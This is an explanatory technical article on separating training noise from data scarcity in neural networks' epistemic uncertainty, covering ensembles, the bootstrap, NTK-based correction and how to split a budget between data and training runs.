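# Using epistemic uncertainty to choose between more training and more data, and to explore with upper confidence bounds

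## What is epistemic uncertainty, and where does it come from?

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. In machine learning, the term usually refers to how far a trained model's prediction may be from the best prediction possible from the same input. Estimating it can help engineers decide whether to train the model more or collect more data. It can also steer a system that learns by trial towards options it has little information about. Such exploration often relies on an upper confidence bound, where the system adds an uncertainty estimate to each option's predicted reward and picks the option with the highest total.

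Most work on this subject concerns neural networks trained by supervised learning. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a description of a flat, into an output, such as a predicted rent. Supervised learning trains the network on examples with known answers. A loss measures how far the network's answers are from the known ones, and gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

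Training is random in two main ways. The weights start at randomly drawn values, which is called random initialisation, and most training runs go through the examples in small shuffled batches, so the data order is random too. A number called the seed fixes both. Training with the same code and data but a different seed produces a slightly different network. Longer training does not necessarily remove the difference, because many settings of a large network's weights fit the examples about equally well, and gradient descent tends to end up at one close to where it started.

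### Chance and ignorance

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the common example of a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the next flip. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), the randomness in the outcome itself, and more flips do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is your uncertainty about whether the coin is fair, and it shrinks with more flips. After ten flips, your estimate of the chance of heads has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and after a thousand flips, about 1.6.

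Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data one can collect, so the common textbook definition of it as whatever more data would remove needs a qualification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample with two kinds of input. Every training example is of the first kind, and its label is a fair coin flip. Inputs of the second kind all have the same label, a single hidden bit. A learner that must predict the second kind doesn't know this bit. A million more training examples of the first kind wouldn't reveal it, but one labelled example of the second kind would. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, avoid the problem by defining epistemic uncertainty more widely, as what more data, a better-specified model or a different learning algorithm could reduce.

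*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) lists several distinct mathematical quantities that researchers have called epistemic uncertainty, some based on variance and others on information theory. For a network that predicts a number, the variance version is the easiest to break into components.

### Four predictors and the gaps between them

Huang, Lam and Zhang of Columbia University published this analysis in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021). The definitions here follow their 2023 revision, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. The analysis compares four predictors for the same input. Suppose the input describes a flat and the task is to predict its monthly rent.

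- **B, the best possible predictor.** It gives the average rent of all flats that fit the description, and with squared error as the loss nothing that uses only the description can do better. What error remains is aleatoric, since two flats with the same description still let for different sums.
- **L, the predictor reached with unlimited data.** This is where the chosen network and training recipe would end up, averaged over seeds, if the supply of examples never ran out.
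- **A, the average over all seeds on the actual data.** Take the n examples that exist, train a network on them with every possible seed, and average the predictions. Nobody can do this in full, though a handful of seeds gives a rough version.
- **F, the single network obtained.** One dataset, one seed, one training run. This is usually all that the engineer has.

The distance from the network in hand to the best possible one then splits into three gaps:

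F − B = (L − B) + (A − L) + (F − A)

L − B is shared error, which every run makes no matter how many examples it gets. A − L is sampling uncertainty, which exists because n examples represent the world imperfectly. F − A is training noise, which comes from the random seed. Huang and colleagues call these three terms model approximation error, data variability and procedural variability, respectively.

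For example, if B is €1,000, L is €1,040, A is €980 and F is €1,010, then the shared error is +€40, the sampling uncertainty is −€60 and the training noise is +€30. By luck, these errors nearly cancel, so the network is only €10 out. Another seed could easily have given €950 with the same data and recipe.

The 2021 paper measured training noise as the distance from the network that fits the training data best, rather than from A. This reference is hard to use for neural networks because there is no unique best fit and no training run finds one exactly. It also required assuming that the average distance from the best fit is the same for every training set. In June 2023 Huang and colleagues added a note to the draft calling this assumption too restrictive in practice. Using A as the reference avoids the difficulty because, by definition, training noise then averages to zero over seeds for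 any given dataset.

Shared error gets the least attention in this scheme. Huang and colleagues treat it as negligible for very wide networks because they can approximate any continuous function. Jiménez and colleagues disagree, pointing out that with finite data, the regularisation used in training (penalties that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely) can make the average prediction wrong even when the network could represent the truth. The mean of A over many training sets then differs from L. This difference is also part of shared error, because averaging over seeds and datasets does not remove it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls this part of the uncertainty invisible because networks that all make the same mistake agree with one another.

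This scheme assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The gaps are also not fully separate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that changing a dataset's size or composition can make training more or less stable, so adding data can also change the training noise.

### The variance formula

For one flat and one run, nobody can observe the gaps. Their typical size is another matter. Imagine repeating the whole project many times, each time with n fresh examples and a fresh seed, and writing down what each network predicts for the same flat. The law of total variance splits the spread of those predictions in two:

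Var(F) = Var(A) + E[Var(F | data)]

Var(A) is the variance of the seed average A across training sets, which is sampling uncertainty. The other term, training noise, is the variance across seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. To see why the two add up to exactly Var(F), write the deviation of F from its overall mean as (F − A) plus the deviation of A from that mean, and square it. For any given dataset, A is fixed and F − A averages to zero across seeds, so the product of the two pieces averages to zero and only the squares are left.

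Var(F) does not include shared error, which is the same in every repetition and so has no variance. But the expected squared error on a new flat is the aleatoric variance, plus the square of the shared error, plus Var(F). A small Var(F) therefore does not guarantee a good prediction.

The split is older than the 2021 paper. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) used the same law in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* to find out why wide networks generalise well. For each width they trained a hundred networks, varying both the training sample and the seed. On two image datasets, the variance due to seeds fell as networks grew wider, once they were large enough to fit their training data easily, while the variance due to sampling levelled off. Huang and colleagues added formal definitions of the sources, ways to estimate them, and the idea of comparing them to make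 decisions.

*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) shows, however, that the law's split depends on whether one fixes the data or the seed first. Some of the variation comes from the seed and the data jointly, because a seed can be unlucky with one dataset but not another. This joint part falls in the training-noise term if one fixes the data first, as above, and in the sampling term if one fixes the seed first. The choice can reverse a conclusion about the source of error. For example, test error can rise sharply near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, and the two orders attribute that rise to different sources. Fixing the data first makes sense for an engineer who can average over seeds but has only one dataset, since averaging over seeds removes the joint part along with the rest of the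 seed's effect.

In practice people use an approximate form:

Var(F) ≈ σ²/n + τ²

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² measures how strongly the prediction for this flat depends on which examples were drawn, and τ² is the variance across seeds. Both σ² and τ² differ from one input to another. The 1/n appears for the same reason as in the coin example, because each training example shifts the seed average a little and the shifts partly cancel. In 2023 Huang and colleagues derived this behaviour for extremely wide networks, where neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory gives a formula for the trained network. Their result needs the strong conditions that training uses the whole dataset at every step and runs to completion, which leaves the initial weights as the only source of seed randomness.

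The claim that τ² does not depend on n rests more on observation than on proof. In 2021, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 200 and on 1,000 examples of artificial data, a sum of sine functions with noise added. With 32 input variables, their estimate of σ²/n fell from 0.0017 to 0.0004, roughly the expected fivefold drop, while their estimate of τ² barely changed, from 0.0035 to 0.0033.

The later experiments gave less consistent results. They include a corrected predictor that is meant to cancel the seed's effect, so the difference between its squared error and that of an ordinary network roughly measures the training noise. Between 128 and 1,024 examples, this difference fell from 0.0030 to 0.0024 with 16 input variables, but from 0.00030 to 0.00006 with two. The networks also grew wider as the data grew, which may account for part of the drop. It seems safer to treat τ² as constant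 over modest changes in n than over a tenfold increase.

### Averaging several networks

The seed is under the engineer's control, so there is an obvious remedy for training noise: train m networks on the same data with different seeds and average their predictions. This is a deep ensemble. Given the data, the m networks are independent draws around the same A, and the variance of their average is 1/m of the variance of one. The seed average A stays exactly where it was, because no new examples have come in. Hence

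Var(average of m networks) ≈ σ²/n + τ²/m

With the 2021 estimates for 32 input variables and 200 examples, a single network has a variance of about 0.0052. Averaging five networks reduces it to 0.0024, and adding more seeds can't reduce it below 0.0017. With only two input variables, σ²/n was 0.00018 and τ² was 0.00004, so averaging five networks reduces the variance by about 15%, and most of the variance can be reduced only with more data.

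An ensemble also lets us estimate τ² at a given input from the spread of its members' predictions. The spread gives no direct information about σ²/n, because all the members trained on the same examples.

Statisticians use the bootstrap to imitate drawing a new dataset by resampling the old one. The classic version draws n examples with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then retrains the network and repeats the process. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) prefer to give every example a random weight, so that each network still trains on all of the data. Either way, a retrained network normally gets a new seed as well, so the raw spread of bootstrap predictions mixes sampling uncertainty with training noise. The direct way to separate them is to train networks with several seeds on each resampled dataset, which multiplies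 the number of training runs by the number of seeds.

### What the split was for

One reason Huang and colleagues gave in 2021 for wanting these numbers was to decide where to put effort. They argued that if training noise is larger than sampling uncertainty, one should put more work into training than into collecting data, and the reverse if sampling uncertainty is larger. In the formula, σ²/n shrinks with more examples and τ²/m shrinks with more training runs. But the comparison covers only these two variances, so an engineer whose network's error is mainly shared could follow the advice and gain little from either more examples or more training runs.

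The other use was guiding exploration. An online learner, such as a system that chooses which article to show each visitor, gets feedback only on the article it chose. The upper-confidence-bound approach adds epistemic uncertainty to each article's predicted reward, which gives rarely shown articles a chance. Huang and colleagues mentioned this use in their introduction but did not test it, and in their conclusion they left online learning to future work. The 2023 paper also mentions exploration, but its main experiments deal with confidence intervals and prediction accuracy.

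For planning, it is enough to know which term is larger, but an online learner also needs its exploration bonus to shrink as evidence comes in. Each time the system shows an article, n goes up by one for that article and σ²/n falls. If τ² stays roughly constant, a bonus based on disagreement between seeds could keep sending the learner back to an article it already has plenty of data on.

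## How can training noise be told apart from data scarcity?

The most direct way to separate them is to repeat the whole project on several datasets with several seeds, and compare how much the prediction moves in each direction. Suppose an engineer has four independent sets of n rental listings and trains three networks on each, with a new seed every time. For one flat, the twelve networks predict these monthly rents in euros:

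| Training set | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 910 | 930 | 980 | 940 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,060 | 1,030 | 700 |
| 4 | 960 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 990 | 700 |

Networks in the same row trained on the same listings, so their differences can only come from the seed. The variances in the last column average 900, which is the estimate of the training noise τ². The corresponding standard deviation is €30.

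The row averages have a variance of 1,400, but part of that is training noise. Each average covers only three seeds, so it still contains a third of the seed variance, and that third is 300. Subtracting it leaves 1,100 for the sampling uncertainty σ²/n, or a standard deviation of about €33. The sampling variance is therefore about 1.2 times the seed variance. Without the correction, the ratio would be more than 1.5.

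The correction is the τ²/m term of the ensemble formula, with m = 3. It assumes only that the seeds are independent.

Twelve networks are too few to show which part is larger. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance of the row averages runs from about 450 to 19,500, because there are only four averages, and the interval for the seed variance runs from about 410 to 3,300. The corrected figure can come out negative, which usually means that the sampling uncertainty is too small for the grid to detect.

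The bigger obstacle is the data, because anyone who had four independent sets of listings would normally combine them and train on everything. Splitting one large dataset into four gives a valid grid, but only for networks trained on a quarter of the data.

### Replacing fresh datasets with the bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids this problem by reweighting the one available dataset. Jain and Bates built such a grid for classifiers, which output a probability for each class, and measured epistemic uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. Entropy is 0 bits when a classifier is certain and 1 bit when it splits its probability equally between two classes. Their measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero when all the networks output the same probabilities, even if each network is unsure.

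To split this total, they added an intermediate step, which is to average the networks that share a reweighted dataset and take the entropy of those averages:

Resampling part = entropy of the overall average − mean entropy of the dataset averages

Seed part = mean entropy of the dataset averages − mean entropy of the single networks

For example, suppose two networks trained on one reweighted dataset give a photograph a 90% and a 70% chance of showing a cat, and two networks trained on another give 60% and 40%. The dataset averages are 80% and 50%, and the overall average is 65%. The entropy of the overall average is 0.934 bits. The mean entropy is 0.861 bits for the two dataset averages and 0.823 bits for the four single networks. The resampling part is the difference between the first two figures, 0.073 bits, and the seed part is the difference between the last two, 0.038 bits.

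Jain and Bates proved that the total approaches mutual information, a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, as the data grow. Mutual information is how much knowing the right weights would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the label. The proof assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly and that only one setting of the weights does so. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

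The method requires training many networks. For each of three tasks, Jain and Bates trained 650 networks: 25 seeds on each of 25 reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25 on the original data. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, they used 10 datasets and 10 seeds, for a total of 110 networks at about eight hours each. As in the rent example, averaging over a limited number of seeds leaves some seed noise in the resampling part, roughly 1/25 of the seed part with 25 seeds and 1/10 with 10.

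The ordinary ensemble was included to check what its disagreement measures. Its estimate was 84% to 98% of the seed part across the four tasks, and the rank correlation between the two over the test inputs was at least 0.94 on every task.

### Testing ensembles against repeated datasets

Reweighting can't supply examples that the original dataset lacks. Jiménez and colleagues therefore ran the full grid on artificial data, where they could generate new datasets freely. Their task had one input between 0 and 1. The true curve oscillates quickly on the left, where the labels have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. They drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each with different initial weights. They call the distribution of predictions over datasets and initial weights the reference distribution, and compared its variance with the disagreement in a deep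 ensemble of 10 networks.

The ensemble's disagreement was less than the total variance, but much closer to it after the part due to data sampling was removed from the total. This is expected when all the networks share one dataset.

Averaged over the test inputs, however, the shortfall was larger. With 500 training examples, the reference variance was 0.013 and the ensemble's was 0.004. Jiménez and colleagues found that training noise was the larger part of the variance at almost every input. If that holds at this size, training noise alone was more than 0.006, and the ensemble missed some of that too. At 100 examples the gap was wider, 0.041 against 0.007, but the ensemble members had trained for half as many passes through the data as the reference networks, so the two variances aren't directly comparable.

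They repeated the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They split the data into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was training noise. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, fairly close to the training noise and about a third below the total.

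Training each ensemble member on its own bootstrap sample did not improve the ensemble in this test. With samples 60% the size of the training set, bootstrap ensembles gave 0.0082 on the taxi data. Approximate Bayesian methods, which try to sample plausible settings of the weights, were also inaccurate. Variational inference gave 0.0055, below the reference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.1148, almost nine times the reference.

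### Ensemble variance and batching

Training hundreds of networks takes too much compute for most projects. In 2021 Huang and colleagues proposed three estimators that need less compute, and any two of them are enough to separate training noise from data scarcity.

The simplest method is ensemble variance, which estimates τ² by summing the squared deviations of a deep ensemble's m predictions from their average and dividing by m − 1. Small ensembles give poor estimates. With five networks and normally distributed predictions, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. With the 50 networks that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, it runs from 0.7 to 1.55 times the estimate.

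Their second estimator, batching, cuts the dataset into K equal slices and trains one network on each slice, with its own seed. It works in three steps:

1. A network trained on n/K examples has K times the sampling variance of one trained on n, so its total variance is Kσ²/n + τ².
2. The variance among the K predictions, S², estimates this quantity.
3. Dividing by K gives S²/K ≈ σ²/n + τ²/K, which is the variance of an ensemble of K networks trained on the full data.

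Each slice must get only one network, because an ensemble on every slice would shrink the seed term twice and make the result too small. Training K networks, one on each small slice, takes about as much compute as training one network on all the data.

Subtracting τ²/K from the batching estimate of total variance leaves σ²/n, the sampling uncertainty. In the 2021 experiment with 32 input variables and 1,000 examples, batching with five slices estimated the total variance at 0.0012, compared with 0.0011 from repeating the whole experiment 100 times. Ensemble variance gave τ² = 0.0033, so τ²/5 is 0.00066 and about 0.0005 remains for sampling uncertainty. Repeating the experiment gave 0.0004 for the same quantity.

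The subtraction is valid only if τ² is the same for a network trained on a slice as for one trained on all the data. If τ² were twice as large on the slices in this example, the excess of 0.00066 would more than double the estimate of sampling uncertainty, and the engineer would buy data to reduce uncertainty that came partly from the random seed. The 2023 note on the draft also criticised the method's related assumption that training noise and sampling variation are uncorrelated.

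### A formula for the trained network

The third estimator, and the method that replaced all three in 2023, both rely on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. When a network is very wide, each weight hardly moves during training, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Fitting a linear model by squared error has an exact solution. For a network that starts from a random function s and trains on inputs x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the solution is

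F(x) = s(x) + Σ wᵢ(x) · [yᵢ − s(xᵢ)]

The bracket is the untrained network's error on training example i. Training adds a weighted sum of these errors to the initial function. The weights come from the kernel k, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs:

w(x) = (K + λnI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the network's weights near their starting values.

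With the usual initialisation, the random functions s average to zero over seeds. The seed average is therefore A(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · yᵢ, and subtracting it from F gives the training noise:

F(x) − A(x) = s(x) − Σ wᵢ(x) · s(xᵢ)

The labels cancel out, so in this theory changing them would not affect training noise, which depends on the initial function and on where the training inputs lie.

### The influence-function estimate

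An influence function measures how much a prediction changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. If the effects are known, no retraining is needed to estimate sampling uncertainty:

σ²/n ≈ (1/n²) · Σ IFᵢ²

where IFᵢ is the influence of example i on the prediction at x. For a plain average of n numbers, IFᵢ is the distance of number i from the average, and the formula becomes the familiar variance of a mean. In 2021 Huang and colleagues derived the influence for the NTK formula. When s averages to zero, their expression amounts to n · wᵢ(x) · (yᵢ − A(xᵢ)), minus the average of this quantity over all the examples. An example therefore has a large influence if the prediction leans on it heavily and the seed average fits it badly.

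In their experiments with 200 examples, this estimate was 2% to 14% higher than the figure from 100 repetitions. With 1,000 examples it was up to about 50% higher, although the figures at that size are so small that rounding accounts for part of the difference.

The estimate needs no training runs beyond those used to find the seed average, and the formula can replace even those. However, it requires storing and inverting the matrix K, which has n² entries. For 100,000 examples, that is ten billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes. The estimate can also be too small when the penalty is very weak. The network then fits every training label almost exactly, so the errors yᵢ − A(xᵢ) shrink towards zero and the estimate shrinks with them, even if a fresh dataset would give a different prediction.

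Jain and Bates used influence functions to estimate the uncertainty of a single network that reads handwritten digits. Their estimate was about ten times smaller than one from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied predictions. They suspect the estimate is small because a single network contains no information about seed noise. But influences would also be small if the network fit its training data closely, and dropout isn't a reliable benchmark, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap is due to the seed.

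### Subtracting the noise with one extra network

In their 2023 paper Huang and colleagues used the label-free form of the noise to remove it. Their procedural-noise-correcting predictor works as follows:

1. Draw initial weights and train a network on the data as usual. Its prediction is F(x).
2. Return to the same initial weights and train a second network on the same inputs, with every label set to zero.
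3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first.

This works because setting the labels in the formula to zero gives the second network's output as s(x) − Σ wᵢ(x) · s(xᵢ), which is the training noise of the first. This output is generally nonzero away from the training inputs, because gradient descent ends at a solution close to the initial weights, which still depends on s there. Subtracting the second network's output from the first's gives A(x), the average over all seeds, with only two training runs.

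On artificial data with 16 input variables and 1,024 examples, a single network had a mean squared error of 0.0032. An ensemble of two, which takes the same compute as the corrected predictor, had 0.0019, and an ensemble of five had 0.0012. The corrected predictor had 0.0007, and it had the lowest error in every setting tested.

The correction also lets the bootstrap use less computation. Corrected predictions contain no seed noise, so any spread among them comes from the data, and each resampled dataset doesn't need many seeds. Huang and colleagues used this to build confidence intervals in two ways. Batching computes a corrected prediction on each slice of the data. The cheap bootstrap computes one on the original data and one on each of a few resampled datasets. Both methods widen the interval to allow for the small number of repetitions.

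In principle, either method works with four networks, but with so few repetitions a 95% interval extends 12.7 estimated standard errors each side of the prediction, instead of the usual two. The experiments used four slices (eight networks) or four resamples (ten networks), which reduces the multiplier to about three.

The intervals were tested on 100 fresh datasets per setting by counting how often a 95% interval contained the true value at one test input. On the sum-of-sines data, with 2 to 16 input variables and 128 to 1,024 examples, batching intervals contained it 95% to 99% of the time, cheap bootstrap intervals 97% to 100%, and dropout intervals 86% to 99%. With 16 input variables, the width of the batching intervals fell from 0.107 to 0.039 as the data grew eightfold, close to the factor of √8 that theory predicts.

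Real datasets have no known true value, so the experiments on housing, concrete and building-energy data treated one recorded label as the truth and added artificial noise to the training labels 40 times. Coverage was 97.5% to 100% for batching, 92.5% to 100% for the cheap bootstrap and 67.5% to 90% for dropout. This is a weaker test because the training inputs never changed.

The guarantees apply to infinitely wide networks that use squared error, process the whole dataset at every step and train to completion. Huang and colleagues tried to approximate these conditions as closely as they could by using 32 hidden neurons per training example in each layer and tuning the learning rates to keep the weights near their starting point. They did not estimate the error that finite width introduces, and they left classification to later work. If a network's weights move far during training, the second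 network may no longer reproduce the first one's noise.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it estimates | Training cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of datasets and seeds | Both parts | Datasets × seeds | Independent datasets exist |
| Bootstrap grid | Both parts | Reweighted datasets × seeds | Reweighting imitates fresh data |
| Ensemble variance | τ² | m networks | Enough seeds |
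| Batching | σ²/n + τ²/K | K networks on n/K examples each | τ² is the same on a slice |
| Influence function | σ²/n | None, but an n × n matrix to invert | Very wide network that does not fit every label |
| Noise-correcting predictor | A(x), and σ²/n with resampling | Two networks per dataset or resample | Very wide network, full-batch training to completion |

### Does training noise depend on the data?

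Despite its name, training noise depends on the data as well as the training procedure, as the NTK formula shows. With a single training input x₁ and a negligible penalty, the only weight is w(x) = k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁), and the training noise at an input x is s(x) − w(x) · s(x₁). At x₁, the weight is 1 and the noise is zero, because every seed fits the label there. At an input that the kernel treats as unrelated to x₁, the weight is zero and training leaves the random initial function s(x) unchanged.

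For a numerical example of the cases in between, suppose that rents are measured as differences from the city average, that the untrained network's output has a standard deviation of €50 at every input, and that w(x) equals the correlation ρ between s(x) and s(x₁). The variance of the noise is then 2,500 · (1 − ρ²). Suppose also that the one label has aleatoric noise with a standard deviation of €60. Drawing the label again would change the seed average by ρ times the change in the label.

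| Similarity to the training input (ρ) | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation across fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €60 |
| 0.9 | €22 | €54 |
| 0.5 | €43 | €30 |
| 0 | €50 | €0 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Far from the training input, fresh labels make no difference because the seed average is always the city average, so disagreement between seeds is the only sign that the network has learned nothing about this kind of flat. A second training example nearby would reduce that disagreement, so a large τ² at some input can be a sign of missing data. Averaging more seeds would also lower the variance there, but the average would still be a guess unsupported by data. Distance here is measured by the kernel and need not match ordinary distance.

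In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, τ² barely changed between 200 and 1,000 examples. Part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues measured it at the centre of the region the data came from. With 32 variables, 1,000 points cover that region hardly better than 200 do.

The penalty may also affect how training noise changes as data are added. Suppose all n training examples sit at the same input x₁. According to the formula, a fraction λ/(k(x₁, x₁) + λ) of the initial function remains there for any n, because the penalty term λn grows with the data. With λ fixed, training noise therefore falls as data fill in the gaps, then levels off above zero. In the 2023 experiments λ was only 10⁻¹⁰, and with two input variables the training noise fell steeply.

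Jiménez and colleagues also found that training noise fell in their one-variable task as the datasets grew from 50 to 100 to 500 examples. They had expected this, reasoning that the starting weights matter less once the network has seen more data. Fifty examples leave gaps along a curve that oscillates that quickly, and new data could still fill them.

A constant τ² is therefore a reasonable approximation where the data are already dense, but a poor one at inputs unlike anything in the training set. To check a particular input, an engineer can train a few seeds on half of the data and a few on all of it, then see whether the seeds trained on all of it disagree less at that input.

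## When does better training pay more than more data?

Better training helps more when most of a network's variance comes from the random seed and the engineer has averaged only a few networks. More data helps more once the seed part of the variance, τ²/m, falls below the sampling part, σ²/n.

The 2021 experiments by Huang and colleagues supply numbers for an example. With 16 input variables and 500 training examples, they estimated the sampling uncertainty at 0.0004 and the training noise at 0.0020, so the seed accounted for five-sixths of a single network's variance. Putting these figures into the ensemble formula σ²/n + τ²/m gives the variance for other combinations:

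| Networks | Examples | σ²/n | τ²/m | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

Doubling the data reduces a single network's variance by about 8%, while training five networks instead of one reduces it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited data, a single network would have a variance of 0.0020, which is higher than that of an ensemble of two trained on the original 500 examples. Huang and colleagues also measured the variance of five-network ensembles directly and got 0.0007 with 500 examples and 0.0006 with 1,000, close to the 0.0008 and 0.0006 in the table.

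Doubling the data removes half of the sampling variance, and averaging five networks instead of one removes four-fifths of the seed variance. The two reductions would be equal if the sampling variance were 1.6 times the seed variance. Here that would happen at about 60 examples, which is too few to trust the 1/n rule with 16 input variables.

A more useful comparison is between doubling the data, which halves σ²/n, and doubling the number of networks, which halves τ²/m. The gains are equal when σ²/n and τ²/m are the same size. In this example that happens at five networks, where either doubling reduces the variance from 0.0008 to 0.0006. With fewer than five networks, doubling their number reduces the variance more, and with more than five, doubling the data does.

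### The cheapest mix for a fixed budget

Examples and training runs have different prices, so equal gains do not mean equal value for money. Suppose each example costs c and each training run costs k, whatever the size of the dataset. The budget is then

B = c·n + k·m

One more example reduces the variance by about σ²/n², and one more network reduces it by about τ²/m². At the cheapest mix, the last euro spent on data must reduce the variance by as much as the last euro spent on training, since otherwise moving a euro from one to the other would help. This gives

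σ²/(c·n²) = τ²/(k·m²)

and therefore

n/m = (σ/τ)·√(k/c)

In the example, σ² is 0.0004 × 500 = 0.2 and τ² is 0.002, so σ/τ is 10. If an example costs €1 and a training run costs €100, the best mix is 100 examples for every network. A budget of €1,000 then pays for 500 examples and five networks, with a variance of 0.0008. The variance would be 0.0022 with either 900 examples and one network or 100 examples and nine networks, which cost the same. The best number of examples per network grows with the square root of the price of a training run relative to that of an example, so if training runs became four times as expensive, it would only double.

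An engineer who already has data should ignore what it cost when deciding what to buy next. At the same prices, someone with 2,000 examples should train 20 networks before buying more data.

The price k should include the cost of running a network as well as training it, because an ensemble runs every member for each prediction. If the engineer expects to make a million predictions at €0.0001 per network, each extra network adds €100 in running costs. That doubles k and raises the best ratio from 100 to about 141 examples per network.

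Fixed-price training runs are unusual, however. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a run on twice as many examples takes about twice as long. Let g be the cost of training one network per example, so that the budget becomes

B = c·n + g·n·m

Each example now costs c + g·m, because every network trains on it. Substituting n = B/(c + g·m) into the variance formula gives

variance = σ²·c/B + σ²·g·m/B + τ²/m

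The price of an example appears only in the first term, which does not depend on m. The other two terms are smallest when

m = (τ/σ)·√(B/g)

For a given budget, more expensive data therefore means fewer examples but the same number of networks. With c at €1, g at €0.20 and a budget of €1,000, the best mix is about seven networks and 417 examples, with a variance of 0.00077. This is slightly better than five networks on 500 examples, which cost the same. With €4,000, the best mix is about 14 networks and 1,050 examples, with a variance of 0.00033. If each run still cost €100 whatever its size, the variance at €4,000 would be 0.0002.

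These formulas rest on several assumptions:

- σ² and τ² stay the same as n and m change.
- The new examples come from the same source as the old ones.
- Each network trains to completion, and the seeds are independent.
- The variance at one input, or an average over typical inputs, is what the engineer cares about.
- Shared error stays the same whatever the engineer buys.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose we can get as many examples as we want, and the only limit is N, the total number of examples that all the networks together can process. Then there is no reason to train the m networks on the same data, and giving each its own examples makes the variance of their average σ²/N + τ²/m. This keeps falling as m grows, so according to the formula it is best to train N networks on one example each. Their average would be useless, because a network trained on one example learns almost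 nothing and averaging cannot remove errors that all the networks share. The budget formulas are reliable only when each network gets enough data and enough training.

### How large are the two parts on real data?

Huang and colleagues also estimated both parts on small public datasets, at the average input of each. The training noise was 0.0091 and the sampling uncertainty 0.0002 on Boston house prices, 0.0020 and 0.0001 on wine quality, and 0.0013 and 0.0001 on the resistance of yacht hulls. Based on these ratios, it would take an average of about 45 networks for the house prices, 20 for the wine and 13 for the yachts to reduce the training noise to the level of the sampling uncertainty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sampling uncertainty is small because these labels contain less noise than their artificial ones, and they recommend ensembles.

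The exact ratios are doubtful, because the paper's batching method gives roughly twice as much sampling uncertainty as influence functions do. It estimated the total variance of a five-network ensemble at 0.0023 for the house prices, 0.0006 for the wine and 0.0005 for the yachts. Subtracting a fifth of the training noise leaves about 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.0002 for sampling uncertainty. Training noise would then equal sampling uncertainty at about 19, 10 and 5 networks. Training noise is still larger for a single network, but the number of networks worth training changes by a factor of two or more.

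The size of τ² also depends on settings that take no extra compute to change. Young showed that when the networks fit their training data exactly, the variance among them is proportional to the square of the scale of their initial weights. Halving that scale would cut the variance to a quarter without adding networks or making the data more informative. A high ratio of training noise to sampling uncertainty can therefore mean that the training recipe needs adjusting. For very wide networks, the noise-correcting predictor also takes little compute, which leaves the rest of the budget for data.

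Jain and Bates compared the seed and resampling parts on larger tasks, using their bootstrap grid and entropy measure. For each task, they fitted a straight line through the origin to the two estimates for each test input. The slope measures the size of the resampling part relative to the seed part. They repeated the comparison with the classic bootstrap on three of the tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Network | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Same ratio, classic bootstrap |
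|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | ResNet-18, an image network, trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 0.30 | not tried |
| AG News (news articles, 4 topics) | 120,000 | TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ISIC 2016 (skin lesions, benign or malignant) | 900 | Small network on features from a pretrained image network | 0.66 | 0.61 |

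The seed part is larger in every row. The margin is smallest for the skin lesions, where there are few examples and the model relies mostly on a pretrained network. Dataset size alone does not explain the order, since ImageNet has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and a higher ratio. But ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

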